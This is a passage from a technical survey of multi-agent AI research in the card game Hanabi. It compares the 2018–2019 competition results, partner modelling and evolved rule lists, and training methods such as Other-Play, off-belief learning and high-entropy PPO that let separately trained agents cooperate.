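So the entrants did not know which partners they would meet, but they had a good idea of what kind of partners these would be. Canaan, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *Generating and Adapting to Diverse Ad-Hoc Cooperation Agents in Hanabi*, see this as a general problem with secret partner pools. A good score may reflect an agent's ability to adapt, or its designer's luck in guessing the pool. A secret pool is also hard to reuse, because once the organisers have published it, later researchers can train on it and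 their scores are no longer comparable with those of the original entrants. Publishing the pool from the start makes results easy to reproduce, but it encourages researchers to build agents that can play only with those partners. Some later tests never publish the partners. Dizdarević and colleagues, for example, keep their partner agents on a server.

### The 2019 competition and its learning track

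For the 2019 edition, at the IEEE Conference on Games in London, the organisers raised the time limit from 40 milliseconds to one second a move. They had taken the old limit from competitions such as General Video Game AI, but a turn-based game doesn't require such speed. They did not want to go much higher because they would have had time for fewer games. An agent that makes about 20 moves a game would make about 140,000 in a mixed track of the 2018 size. These moves would take at most about an hour and a half at 40 milliseconds each, but up to about 39 hours at one second each.

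Walton-Rivers and colleagues also planned a wider range of partners and added a third track, the learning track, in which agents can learn about their partners over many games. The organisers label each strategy in a pool, for example A, B or C, and tell the tested agent its teammates' labels before every game. The labels stay the same throughout and the agent does not restart between games, so it can use what it learns about B in one game the next time it meets B. It can't assume that different labels mean different strategies, because A and C may both be IGGI.

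The score is the average over all games, including those the agent plays before it has learned anything. An agent that learns slowly therefore scores lower, even if it eventually plays very well with everyone. The organisers compare the track to the way people get used to each other's play over an evening of games.

It is not known how well any agent did at this, as there seem to be no published scores for any of the 2019 tracks. *Evaluating the Rainbow DQN Agent in Hanabi with Unseen Partners* (Canaan, Togelius and colleagues, 2020) mentions that Goodman's agent won the competition again in 2019, but gives no scores.

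Walton-Rivers and colleagues also suggested a future variant in which entrants would receive records of the partners' games to study in advance. The Hanabi Challenge paper had proposed something similar a few months earlier.

### The ad hoc test in the Hanabi Challenge paper

Bard and colleagues call their test "ad-hoc teams". As in the mixed track, one agent joins a team of identical partners that it has never met, but most of the other rules are different:

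| | Mixed track (2018) | Ad hoc teams (Bard and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent receives beforehand | Nothing | Ten games that the partners played among themselves |
| Games per partner and team size | 250 | At least 1,000 |
| Seat | Fixed for each deck, partner and team size | Random |
| Time limit | 40 milliseconds a move | None specified |
| Loss of the third life | Team keeps its points | Team scores zero |

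Each trial gives the tested agent the ten sample games, has it play one game in place of a member of the partner team, and then wipes its memory. The 1,000 trials should use at least 100 different sets of sample games, so that the result does not depend on a few especially revealing sets.

The sample games are meant to show the agent what its partners' actions mean when everyone understands them. Suppose the partners use "red" to mean "your newest card is playable". In the recorded games, an attentive agent could notice that players who hear "red" tend to play their newest card next, whether or not it is red. In the mixed track, it would have to discover this during the game, and might lose a life doing so. Bard and colleagues considered giving agents ten practice games with their partners instead, or scoring their first ten games together without any preparation. They thought these options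 might be harder, and chose recorded games to focus the test on recognising what others intend.

The larger number of games makes the averages more precise. When Canaan, Togelius and colleagues paired rule-based bots in two-player games, the scores for a given pair had a standard deviation of up to 4.77 points. With that much variation, the standard error of an average is 0.30 points over 250 games and 0.15 over 1,000. The mixed track makes up for some of this imprecision by giving all entrants the same decks, which removes part of the luck from comparisons between them.

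Strict scoring greatly lowers scores with reckless partners. In the 2017 study, which used lenient scoring, IGGI averaged 3.26 points with Flawed across all team sizes. The same pair averaged 0.15 in Canaan and colleagues' two-player games, which used strict scoring. The figures are not perfectly comparable, because the second comes from a reimplementation and covers only one team size, but most of the gap probably comes from games in which the team lost its third life.

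Bard and colleagues also ask researchers to report how well each partner team scores without the tested agent. If a team is weak on its own, as Handcrafted's is, a low score with it is not necessarily the agent's fault. They also ask for a cross-table, which lists every partner's average score with every other partner. If partners play as well with each other as with their own copies, their conventions probably do not differ much, and the pool is less diverse than its size suggests. In Canaan and colleagues' cross-table, for example, Piers averages 16.92 with its own copy, 16.85 with IGGI and 17.23 with the van den Bergh bot.

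Researchers have rarely used the full test. Bard and colleagues ran ad hoc games with their own trained agents, but these could not learn from sample games. In 2020, Canaan and colleagues knew of no published agent that could. Bard and colleagues expected that researchers would eventually settle on standard sets of partners for training and testing, but their paper did not provide any.

### Why each team has only two different agents

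In both tests, a five-player team consists of the tested agent and four copies of one partner. Bard and colleagues explain that four different partners might fail because they misunderstand each other. If one follows the newest-card rule and another the chop rule, they will misread each other's hints and lose lives, even if the tested agent understands both. Identical partners at least understand each other, so a drop below their usual score is easier to attribute to the tested agent.

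Walton-Rivers and colleagues give no reason for the same restriction in the mixed track. They seem to have carried it over from the 2017 study, which also placed one agent among copies of another and called this "pairing". One agent in that study had copies of its partners' programs so that it could predict their moves. The competition kept the pairing, but entrants had to predict their partners' moves themselves.

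The restriction also keeps the test small. Seven partners and four team sizes make 28 possible sets of teammates, so playing 250 decks with each takes 7,000 games. If partners could be mixed freely, there would be 329 sets, even ignoring seating order, and the test would take 82,250 games.

Neither test covers a common situation among people, in which several strangers play together and each has their own habits. In a five-player mixed-track game, an agent faces only one unfamiliar strategy, because its four teammates all share it. The 2019 learning track may have allowed several different partners on one team, since the organisers' description says that player 0 might be partner A and player 1 might be partner D.

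## What did the mixed track find, and what does its score measure?

The 2018 competition had two serious entrants. Goodman won both tracks with an agent that searches ahead on every turn. Canaan and colleagues came second in both with lists of rules evolved by artificial selection. The third entry, "thunder", was the framework's random bot renamed, and Walton-Rivers and colleagues kept it in the results for comparison. Goodman's agent led the runner-up by about three points in the mirror track but by only 0.39 in the mixed track. More than half of the mixed-track lead came from a single partner, which may not have been able to play properly.

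### A search that keeps hidden cards hidden

Goodman started from Monte Carlo tree search, a method that had worked well in Go and many other games. The program plays out many imagined games from the current position. In each one it mostly follows the moves that have done best so far, tries one new move, finishes the game quickly with a simple policy, and credits the final score to every move it chose along the way. At each point it picks the action a with the highest value of

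V(a) + C√(log N / n(a))

Here V(a) is the average score after action a, n(a) is how many times the program has tried that action, N is how many times it has reached this point, and C sets how strongly the program favours actions it has rarely tried.

The searching player doesn't know its own hand, so the usual version of the method deals it a random possible hand at the start of each imagined game. It keeps the teammates' real hands, because the searcher can see them. Suppose Ben holds a playable red 2 and has had no hints about it. Playing that card scores a point in every imagined game, so the search predicts that Ben will play it with or without a hint, which makes hints look worthless.

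Goodman's solution, which he calls re-determinizing, is to deal a teammate a new random hand, consistent with the hints they have received, whenever an imagined game reaches their turn. If Ben plays his card without a hint, it may turn out to be a yellow 5, and the team loses a life. His chances are better if someone has told him that it is a 2, so the search can now estimate the hint's value.

After Ben's turn, the program restores his real cards as far as it can. But a yellow 5 that he just played stays in the discard pile, even if the searcher can see the real yellow 5 elsewhere in Ben's hand. The rest of that imagined game is impossible, but its score still influences the search. Goodman acknowledges that this is a significant theoretical weakness.

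His experiments show when the new deals matter. These are average scores with four players and three seconds a move:

| Version of the search | Without new deals | With new deals |
|---|---|---|
| All legal moves, random finish | 3.94 | 5.21 |
| All legal moves, finish by the van den Bergh bot's rules | 18.36 | 18.48 |
| At most nine moves, finish by the van den Bergh bot's rules | 8.97 | 19.84 |
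| The same, plus a convention | – | 20.81 |

The new deals made little difference when the search considered every legal move (up to 32), but they added almost 11 points when Goodman restricted the search to moves suggested by nine rules from the competition's framework. Under the convention in the last row, a hint about a single card in the next player's hand means "you can play this now".

This is the agent that won the mirror track, with a trained network in place of the slow imagined games. The mixed-track entry searches only over its own moves and uses models of its partners to predict theirs. It does not use the new deals because there is no leak to prevent. A model of IGGI, for example, acts only on what IGGI would know.

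### Identifying a partner from its moves

The mixed-track agent updates its beliefs about each partner by Bayes' rule. Suppose it considers only two strategies, A and B, and thinks them equally likely. The partner then makes a move that A would make with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2. The new probability of A is

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

After a second move of the same kind, it is

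(0.8 × 0.8) / (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) ≈ 0.94

Seeing a move that partners A and B are equally likely to make doesn't help tell them apart. Many moves in this pool are like this because the partners share so many rules. For example, IGGI, Piers and VDB-paper all play a safe card when they have one.

Goodman's agent started out strongly favouring one of its ten strategies, its own trained network combined with the "you can play this now" convention. It gave each of the other nine a log-probability of −40. If these are natural logarithms, the favoured strategy started about 2 × 10¹⁷ times as likely as each of the others. A cap kept any one move from counting against a strategy by more than a factor of a million, so another strategy needed at least three moves to catch up. With moves like those in the example, which change the odds by a factor of four, it would need 29, about as many turns as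 a partner gets in a whole two-player game.

So the agent was slow to revise its guess about a partner's strategy unless the partner did something very revealing. Goodman calls the head start "rather arbitrary", but reports that it gave better results than equal starting probabilities, even when all ten strategies were equally common among the partners. It seems to have been more useful to start by assuming that the partner was competent.

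### Evolving a list of rules

Canaan and colleagues began with 200 lists, each a random ordering of up to 72 rules. For the mixed track, each list played 560 games per generation, 20 with each of seven training partners at each of the four team sizes. The 20 best lists survived unchanged. The rest were mostly made by combining the orderings of two successful lists, occasionally with two rules swapped. After 500 generations, they retested the ten best lists over many more games, because a list can top a generation by luck. They also evolved separate lists for two players and for larger teams.

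Some of the rules were new and took account of what a teammate probably meant. Under one, the agent plays a card that a teammate has just pointed out, assuming the hint was an invitation to play it. Under another, the agent chooses hints that are hard to misread. For instance, if a player has three 2s and only one can be played, naming that card's colour may be better than pointing out all three.

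In the researchers' own tests, adding these rules raised the mirror score from 18.38 to 19.07 but the mixed score only from 11.45 to 11.50. The rule that trusts a hint came first in 24 of the 30 best mirror lists and 13 of the 30 best mixed lists. Canaan and colleagues suggest that it led fewer mixed lists because some of the training partners, such as Flawed and the random bot, give random hints as readily as hints about playable cards. The mixed lists often preferred a rule that supplies the missing fact about a useful card, which suits partners that don't play a card until both its colour and its rank are known.

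The ability to work out what a teammate meant by a hint made Hanabi attractive as a test, but with this pool it added about a twentieth of a point to the mixed score.

The finished lists do not adapt. They treat every partner the same way, however it behaves.

### The results by partner

Walton-Rivers and colleagues report these average scores, all under lenient scoring. The last column is the search agent's lead over the evolved lists.

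| | Search agent | Evolved lists | Random agent | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Mirror track** | 20.57 | 17.52 | 1.27 | +3.05 |
| **Mixed track** | 13.24 | 12.85 | 5.12 | +0.39 |
| with Evolved | 18.71 | 18.06 | 7.68 | +0.65 |
| with Piers | 18.09 | 17.57 | 6.89 | +0.52 |
| with VDB-paper | 17.54 | 17.10 | 6.93 | +0.44 |
| with IGGI | 17.15 | 17.20 | 7.08 | −0.05 |
| with Internal | 13.10 | 13.72 | 4.52 | −0.62 |
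| with Handcrafted | 4.61 | 3.01 | 1.00 | +1.60 |
| with Flawed | 3.48 | 3.31 | 1.71 | +0.17 |

The search agent's leads over the evolved lists with the seven partners add up to 2.71 points, and 1.60 of those points, or 59%, come from games with Handcrafted. Handcrafted's only rule for playing cards is meant for finesses, and Walton-Rivers and colleagues suspect from its low scores with everyone that it may not be able to play effectively. Without Handcrafted and Flawed, the search agent averages 16.92 and the evolved lists 16.73, so the average lead falls to 0.19.

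Which entrant scored higher also depended on the partner. The evolved lists did better than the other entrant when paired with Internal and equally well when paired with IGGI, so a pool with more bots like these would have changed the winner.

The organisers give no margins of error, but each entrant played 1,000 games with each partner, which allows a rough estimate. Canaan and colleagues found standard deviations of up to 4.77 points in two-player games between rule-based bots. If scores here vary about as much, the lead with any one partner has a standard error of about 0.2. The leads with IGGI and Flawed could then easily be chance, but most of the others are probably real. The search agent's overall lead with this pool is small but probably also real, since its standard error is about 0.08.

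### Did the winner adapt to its partners?

The table gives some evidence that a searching agent copes better with unfamiliar partners than a list tuned to known ones. Canaan and colleagues had trained their lists with five of the seven partners. The search agent's average lead was only 0.09 points with those five, but 1.13 with the two new bots, Evolved and Handcrafted.

But two partners is a small sample, and one of them could barely play. Neither was on the search agent's list of ten strategies, so the agent can't have done well by identifying them correctly. It may have found a listed strategy that was close enough, or it may just have played better in general. An entry that used the same search without the partner model would have shown which, but the competition had none.

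The results with Flawed suggest that the partner model helped little. Flawed was on the list, and agents can score higher with it if they understand how it plays. In the 2017 study by Walton-Rivers and colleagues, a search agent that had a copy of its partners' program averaged 4.82 points with Flawed, while the best rule-based bot averaged 3.26. The competition's winner scored only 3.48, although it had 40 milliseconds per move, compared with one second for the search agent.

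The same study gives an idea of how much an agent could gain by knowing its partners. Across the whole pool, the agent with copies of its partners' programs beat the best of the other agents by only 0.4 points with three players, 0.5 with four and 0.7 with five. With two players it did much worse than simple rule-based agents, which Walton-Rivers and colleagues attribute to the random moves in its simulated games. Its search was fairly weak, and a stronger one might have gained more from the same knowledge.

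Walton-Rivers and colleagues conclude that modelling its partners does not seem to have given the winner much of an advantage. They suggest that the choice of partners or the modelling technique may explain this. Both explanations are plausible, because the agent was slow to revise its first guess and most of the competent partners needed similar play from a teammate. Canaan and colleagues later wrote that such a test should ideally avoid a pool in which one agent that never adapts plays well with everyone. By that standard the 2018 pool was poor, since their own fixed lists had achieved 97% of the winner's score.

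### How much of the score belongs to the partners?

The random agent averaged 1.27 points with copies of itself and 5.12 in the mixed track. The agent was the same in both, so the difference is due to its partners. Since a random agent can score 5.12, almost two-fifths of the winner's score, a mixed-track score of 5 is not evidence of cooperative ability.

The results by team size make this clearer:

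| | 2 players | 3 players | 4 players | 5 players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror: search agent | 20.63 | 20.98 | 20.89 | 19.79 |
| Mirror: evolved lists | 18.50 | 17.89 | 17.40 | 16.31 |
| Mirror: random agent | 1.18 | 1.28 | 1.32 | 1.28 |
| Mixed: search agent | 13.99 | 14.13 | 12.83 | 12.00 |
| Mixed: evolved lists | 13.40 | 13.66 | 12.58 | 11.77 |
| Mixed: random agent | 1.79 | 4.71 | 6.50 | 7.45 |

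In the mixed track, the random agent's score rises from 1.79 with one partner to 7.45 with four because it makes a smaller share of the team's moves, half in a two-player game and a fifth in a five-player game. Team size alone doesn't explain the rise, since the agent's mirror score, from games with copies of itself, hardly changes. Walton-Rivers and colleagues saw the same effect in 2017, when weak agents improved in larger teams and most strong ones got worse. They reasoned that each extra partner is better than a weak agent and worse than a strong one.

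As a result, scores from large teams are a weaker measure of the agent under test. The winner beat the random agent by 12.20 points with two players but by only 4.55 with five, and its lead over the evolved lists shrank from 0.59 to 0.23. The overall score nevertheless weights all team sizes equally.

This dilution also explains part of the contrast between the two tracks, since the better agent fills every seat in a mirror game but only one in a mixed game. If each seat contributed equally, the winner's mirror leads at the four team sizes would shrink to an average of about 0.9 points in the mixed track. The actual lead was less than half of that. The calculation is crude, partly because each entrant used different agents in the two tracks, but it suggests that some of what made the search agent strong in the mirror track did not help with these partners. The "you can play this now" convention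 is a likely example, because the published bots take hints literally.

### A pool built from one set of rules

Bard and colleagues had two objections to the mixed-track results. One is that the winner's score is weak evidence of how well the winner would play with partners that aren't built from published rules or the rules in the competition's framework.

The overlap was considerable. All seven partners used the framework's rules. The evolved lists also used them, along with some new rules, and the search agent chose among moves produced by nine of the framework's rules. An entrant could therefore expect its partners to approach the game much as it did, by playing safe cards, giving hints about playable ones and discarding useless ones.

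Later two-player results from Canaan and colleagues support the objection. Under strict scoring, IGGI averaged about 16 to 17 points with a copy of itself, Piers or the van den Bergh bot. With five Rainbow agents, which had learned by self-play, it averaged between 3.64 and 4.76. The Rainbow agents scored 18 to 19 points with one another, so they were not bad players. Compatibility among the framework's bots evidently doesn't extend to agents that learned the game differently, and the 2018 pool included no such agents.

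### What lenient scoring changes

Bard and colleagues also object to lenient scoring, which they think makes a considerable difference with unfamiliar partners. The difference is clearest for the random agent, which never averaged more than 0.02 points with any partner in Canaan and colleagues' strictly scored two-player games. It averaged 1.79 in the competition's two-player games, so it must have earned almost all of those points in games that the team lost.

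The rule matters much less with Internal, IGGI, Piers and VDB-paper, which never gamble with the team's last life, than with Flawed, which may. With the first four, an entrant would lose points under strict scoring only if it made the fatal mistake itself, and it could avoid this by being equally careful.

Strict scoring would therefore have reduced the scores with Flawed to almost nothing, and perhaps those with Handcrafted too. If both entrants had scored zero with these two partners and kept their scores with the other five, the winner's overall lead would have fallen from 0.39 to 0.13 points. We can't tell how far the true result would have been from this, because Walton-Rivers and colleagues published only average scores, although the framework records how many lives are left at the end of each game.

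Each scoring rule has a drawback with a partner like Flawed. Lenient scoring gives credit for cards played in games the team goes on to lose. Strict scoring lowers nearly everyone's score to zero, which makes it harder, though not impossible, to tell a good teammate from a bad one. Canaan and colleagues trained a Rainbow agent with Flawed as its only partner, and it averaged 1.51 points with Flawed under strict scoring, while none of the rule-based bots averaged more than 0.16.

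### Can the score be corrected for weak partners?

One remedy is to compare each result with what the partners score when playing with copies of themselves, a baseline that Bard and colleagues ask researchers to report. The organisers did not publish one, but other papers allow a partial reconstruction. Canaan and colleagues report that in two-player games with its own copy, Internal averages 11.17 points, IGGI 15.77 and Piers 17.31. Their scoring was strict, but this makes no difference for bots that never lose the last life. The search agent's 13.10 with Internal is 1.9 points above Internal's baseline, although it looks like one of the agent's weaker results. Its 18.09 with Piers is only 0.8 points above that bot's baseline.

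These comparisons are rough, because the baselines are for two players and the competition's averages cover all team sizes. For example, the search agent scored 17.54 with the van den Bergh bot, a real gain of about 1.3 points over the bot's average of 16.25, calculated from the scores Goodman gives for all four team sizes. Using the bot's two-player baseline of 13.39 would put the gain at more than four points, because this bot is unusually weak with two players.

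Subtracting a baseline makes the scores easier to interpret but can't change who wins. Both entrants had the same partners, so subtraction lowers both scores by the same amount and the lead is still 0.39. Dividing the score with each partner by that partner's baseline could change the order, but it would give the most weight to the partners with the lowest baselines. Handcrafted, which scores very poorly with its own copies, would count for even more than it does now.

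It would be more informative to compare each score with the best score achievable with the same partner. The 2017 agent that had a copy of Flawed's program scored 4.82 points with Flawed, which can serve as a provisional target, though a better search might well exceed it. The winner reached 72% of that target and the evolved lists 69%. The other six partners have no such target because Walton-Rivers and colleagues broke down their results by partner only for Flawed.

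## Why do agents trained separately fail together, and what helps?

Most of the mixed-track partners shared one set of rules and played much alike. Agents that learn by self-play, by contrast, often misunderstand each other completely, even when they were trained with the same program and had the same amount of practice. Each training run produces its own conventions, and self-play doesn't reward agents for choosing conventions that separately trained agents would also find. Researchers have since developed training methods to prevent this, and in Hanabi the best methods have almost eliminated the problem among agents trained by the same method.

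### The 2019 cross-tables

Bard and colleagues measured the problem by pairing learned agents with one another. They used the ten best of their 50 two-player actor-critic agents and their best Rainbow agent. Every agent played 1,000 games with each of the others and with a copy of itself. The agents averaged about 20 points or more with their own copies, but their scores fell sharply with other partners, and some agents scored almost zero with every partner except themselves. Four-player teams, in which one agent joined three copies of another, showed the same pattern. A team that lost all three lives scored zero, so an average near zero probably means that this happened in almost every game.

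The actor-critic agents had learned incompatible conventions. In one agent's convention, a colour hint meant that the partner could probably discard its fourth card, and the partner did so after 37% to 45% of such hints, depending on the colour. Another agent used different colours to tell its partner which card to play. Suppose these two agents are paired, and the first hints blue because the second's fourth card is useless. The second agent plays whichever card blue indicates in its own convention, and the team may lose a life. If the second agent hints blue to get a card played, the first may discard its fourth card instead.

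Separate runs of Rainbow, by contrast, learned nearly identical strategies, so Bard and colleagues put only one of the agents in the tables. These agents mostly gave rank hints, typically to show that the newest card was playable. Bard and colleagues suggest that the strategies were so similar because Rainbow remembers only the last action, which leaves it fewer possible strategies, and because it explores so randomly at first that all runs may in effect start learning from the same point.

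### Self-play, cross-play and zero-shot coordination

Researchers now summarise such tables with two averages. Suppose a method is run S times and produces the two-player policies π₁ to π_S. Let J(i, j) be the average score when the agent from run i takes the first seat and the agent from run j takes the second. Then

Self-play = (1/S) × Σᵢ J(i, i)

Cross-play = (1/(S(S − 1))) × Σ J(i, j), summed over all i ≠ j

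The self-play score is the average of the table's diagonal, and the cross-play score is the average of the other entries. With 12 agents, that is 132 ordered pairs for cross-play. A large gap between the scores shows that the agents depend on conventions that agents from other training runs do not share.

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, made cross-play a goal. They imagine several designers whose agents must cooperate in games that nobody knows in advance, as when self-driving cars from different companies meet in unfamiliar traffic. The designers can agree on a general training method, but not on conventions for any particular game. Zero-shot coordination is the problem of choosing a method that lets separately trained agents work together the first time they meet.

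Zero-shot coordination is easier than ad hoc team play in one respect, because the partner's designer is also trying to make an agent that coordinates with strangers. In ad hoc team play, the teammates may be ordinary self-play agents, but an agent usually has some chance to learn about them. Pure zero-shot coordination gives it no time to change its policy. A method can therefore solve zero-shot coordination in Hanabi and still produce agents that play badly in a mixed track.

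### Other-Play

Hu and colleagues illustrate their solution with a game of ten levers. Nine levers pay 1 point and one pays 0.9. Two strangers each pull one lever without talking. If they choose the same one, they receive its payoff; otherwise they get nothing.

Suppose two agents score only if they pull the same lever, and nine levers pay 1 while a tenth pays 0.9. An agent trained by self-play learns to pull one of the nine, since a copy of it will always choose the same one. But nothing distinguishes the nine from one another, so a separately trained partner chooses the same one only one time in nine, for an expected payoff of about 0.11. Two strangers should both pull the lever that pays 0.9, because it is the only one they can both single out. An agent would never learn this through self-play, because pulling that lever with a copy gives up 0.1 for no benefit.

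Other-Play changes the training objective to

π* = argmax over π of E_φ [ J(π¹, φ(π²)) ]

Here π¹ and π² are the two players' parts of the policy, and J is their average score together. φ is a symmetry of the game, a relabelling that leaves the rules and payoffs unchanged, and E_φ is the average over all such relabellings. So an agent practises with a partner that follows the same strategy under different names. In the lever game, φ shuffles the nine levers worth 1. If an agent pulls the third lever, its partner is equally likely to pull any of the nine, so they average 0.11. No relabelling moves the 0.9 lever, so two agents that choose it always get 0.9.

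In Hanabi, the symmetries are the 5! = 120 ways of swapping the five colours, as *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2022) notes. For each practice game, Other-Play gives each player its own random shuffle of the colour names, so when one player says "red", the other may hear "blue". The agents can't learn that "red" means "play your newest card", because the partner might hear a different colour in the next game.

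Hu and colleagues tested this with the Simplified Action Decoder, the learned agent that served as SPARTA's strongest two-player blueprint. They trained 12 agents with each method, using four network designs and three runs of each. They also trained some agents to predict whether each of their cards was playable, safe to discard or neither.

| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
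| Simplified Action Decoder | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| With Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| With the prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| With both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Other-Play raised cross-play scores by almost 13 points and lowered self-play scores very little. The prediction task alone raised cross-play scores slightly more, although it has nothing to do with symmetry. Hu and colleagues think it encourages agents to act on what they know about their cards. Much of the original failure therefore seems to have come from conventions that relied too little on literal information, not only from arbitrary uses of colour.

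Other-Play also allows arbitrary conventions that don't depend on which colour is which. One agent trained with it used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". Shuffling the colours can't prevent this, or stop two agents from using rank hints to point to different positions in the hand. The simplest network design gave almost perfect cross-play, but larger networks learned more varied strategies and did worse. In a small trial, the Other-Play agent scored higher with people than a self-play agent did.

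Another limitation is that someone has to tell the program what the symmetries are, which is easy in Hanabi but may be hard in a more complicated setting. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) presents a method that instead learns relabellings that approximately preserve the expected score, including some that are not exact symmetries of the rules. The method found 11 relabellings for Hanabi, which were then used with Other-Play.

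### Off-belief learning

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, went further and tried to control how conventions form. In self-play, the meaning of a hint depends on when players give it, and when they give it depends on what they expect it to mean. Many different conventions are consistent with this, so each training run may settle on a different one. Off-belief learning removes the circular dependence by fixing the meaning of past actions in advance.

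It starts with a base policy π₀ and trains a new policy π₁. To estimate the value of an action, the program does the following:

1. It takes everything the player has observed so far, including the visible cards, the hints and the earlier moves.
2. It draws a new possible hand for the player, on the assumption that everyone chose their past moves according to π₀. A separate network, trained on games played by π₀, supplies these hands.
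3. It tries the action in this imagined position and lets the partner reply according to π₁, as it currently stands.
4. It adds the points scored to its estimate of what will follow, and trains π₁ towards the total.

In symbols, the value of a history h is

V(h) = Σ_c P(c | h, π₀) × V^π₁(c)

where c is a possible complete position, P(c | h, π₀) is its probability if π₀ had produced the history, and V^π₁(c) is the average score from there if everyone follows π₁. The past and the future thus belong to different policies.

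At level 1, the base policy moves at random. A random player's hints reveal no intentions, so π₁ learns to rely only on their literal information. In the earlier example, Player 0 points out Player 1's only red card, which has a three in eight chance of being playable, based on counting alone. A level 1 player would infer nothing more from the hint and would normally wait for more information before playing the card. But π₁ still learns to give useful hints, because it is trained on the assumption that its teammates will act sensibly on the facts from then on.

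Level 2 uses the level 1 policy as its base. It interprets past hints as coming from a player who was trying to share useful facts, so it can infer more from them. For example, a hint about a red card becomes evidence that the card matters. Each later level builds on the one before it, so conventions develop in a fixed order instead of by accident.

Hu and colleagues prove that each base policy leads to exactly one new policy. The proof works backwards from the end of the game. The base policy π₀ fixes the players' beliefs, and so fixes the value of each possible last move. Those values determine how players make the last move, which determines the value of the move before it, and so on. The new policy gives better actions higher probabilities instead of always choosing the best one, so ties between actions don't create multiple solutions. In principle, separate runs should therefore all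 produce the same agent.

A small game shows why it matters that only the past is random. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. A correct guess earns 10 points and a wrong one costs 10. Alice can signal for free with a lamp, pay 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob can see the animal, or end the game for 1 point. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the methods behaved as follows:

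- **Self-play** used the lamp. Some runs decided that "on" meant cat and others that it meant dog, so pairs from different runs scored either 10 or −10.
- **Off-belief learning** removed the wall at level 1, which gives a reliable 5 points with any partner that does the same.
- **A cognitive hierarchy**, in which each level learns the best response to the levels below, ended the game at level 1 for 1 point. It expected Bob to guess at random even if he could see the animal. At higher levels it went straight to arbitrary lamp signals.

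In two-player Hanabi, Hu and colleagues trained five agents at each level and scored them strictly. They also tested these agents with two kinds of unfamiliar partner. Rank Bot, one of their Other-Play agents, tells its partner what to play mainly with rank hints. Color Bot is similar but relies on colour hints, because it received extra reward for them early in training.

| Method | Self-play | Cross-play | With Rank Bot | With Color Bot |
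|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 22.81 | 4.05 |
| Off-belief, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 10.83 | 13.21 |
| Off-belief, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 15.99 | 18.74 |
| Off-belief, level 3 | 23.93 | 23.68 | 15.61 | 20.68 |
| Off-belief, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 14.46 | 21.78 |

The level 1 result gives a rough estimate of how many points an agent without conventions loses to the shortage of hints. Such an agent can average almost 21 points, less than four below the best two-player self-play score. Both colour and rank were known for more than 60% of the cards it played. For another 28%, only the rank was known, and the plays of this kind that Hu and colleagues inspected were safe whatever the colour.

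Higher levels score better, but the gap between self-play and cross-play grows from 0.07 points at level 1 to 0.34 at level 4. In theory there should be no gap, so it presumably comes from small training errors that each level passes on to the next. Later implementations reduced the gap. In *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) list a cross-play score of 24.30 at level 5 for a later variant, off-team learning. Their own version of off-belief learning also reached 24.30 at level 6, with 24.35 in self-play.

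The last two columns show how little a cross-play score can say about other partners. Other-Play agents average 21.77 with one another and 4.05 with Color Bot. Off-belief learning is much more even, but its score with Rank Bot falls after level 2 while its cross-play keeps rising. The higher levels seem to adopt conventions that suit Color Bot better than Rank Bot. (With a human proxy, level 4 scored about twice as much as Other-Play.)

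Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, later showed that a simpler hierarchy, k-level reasoning, can also work. Each level learns the best response to the level directly below it. Hu and colleagues' earlier version scored only 17.17 in cross-play. Cui and colleagues got competitive results by training all the levels at the same time instead of one after another.

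### Has high-entropy training closed the gap?

Forkel and colleagues found that an ordinary training method does even better in two-player cross-play if one setting is changed. They used independent PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that adjusts the probabilities of actions directly. Such algorithms usually include a small bonus for entropy, a measure of how evenly a policy spreads its choices:

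Entropy = −Σₐ π(a) log π(a)

The entropy coefficient α sets the size of the entropy bonus. Researchers normally use the bonus to keep an agent exploring and choose the α that gives the best self-play. Forkel and colleagues tried much larger values and measured cross-play as well. After training, they removed the randomness by having the agent always take its most probable action.

They explain the effect with a game in which two players each choose one of three actions at the same time. Both receive the payoff in the table:

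| | Partner chooses A | Partner chooses B | Partner chooses C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **You choose A** | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| **You choose B** | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| **You choose C** | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If both players begin with equal probabilities, A and B each earn 1/3 of a point on average and C earns 1. But if the players lean towards A, choosing A becomes more attractive and they lean further. Self-play can therefore end with both players always choosing A or both always choosing B. Either pair scores 2, but a player from one pair scores −2 with a player from the other. The entropy bonus pushes the probabilities back towards equality. When it is strong enough, a slight preference for A over B can't grow. The players still learn that C is better than either, so when they take their most probable action after training, they choose C and score 1 with everyone. In this game, the bonus becomes strong enough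 at an α between 1.0 and 1.2.

Forkel and colleagues prove that every game of this general kind has such a threshold. Above it, training leads to the same policy from any starting point, and that policy treats symmetrical options alike. Unlike Other-Play, the method doesn't need a list of symmetries. The proof assumes that the program stores a separate probability for every possible situation and follows the exact direction of improvement, so it doesn't cover the Hanabi results, which used neural networks. An earlier version of the paper also covered noisy training steps, but Forkel and colleagues found a mistake in that part of the proof and now offer that result as a conjecture.

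They are strong. Each cell shows the self-play score, then the cross-play score. The high coefficient is 0.05 for two to four players and 0.08 for five players. The last column is for a network with separate parts for public and private information.

| Players | α = 0.01 | High α, same network | High α, public-private network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.51 / 15.45 | 24.48 / 24.45 | 24.49 / 24.46 |
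| 3 | 24.76 / 3.57 | 24.48 / 24.28 | 24.66 / 24.55 |
| 4 | 24.59 / 0.31 | 24.34 / 24.10 | 24.55 / 24.30 |
| 5 | 24.09 / 0.32 | 23.32 / 21.27 | 23.73 / 23.59 |

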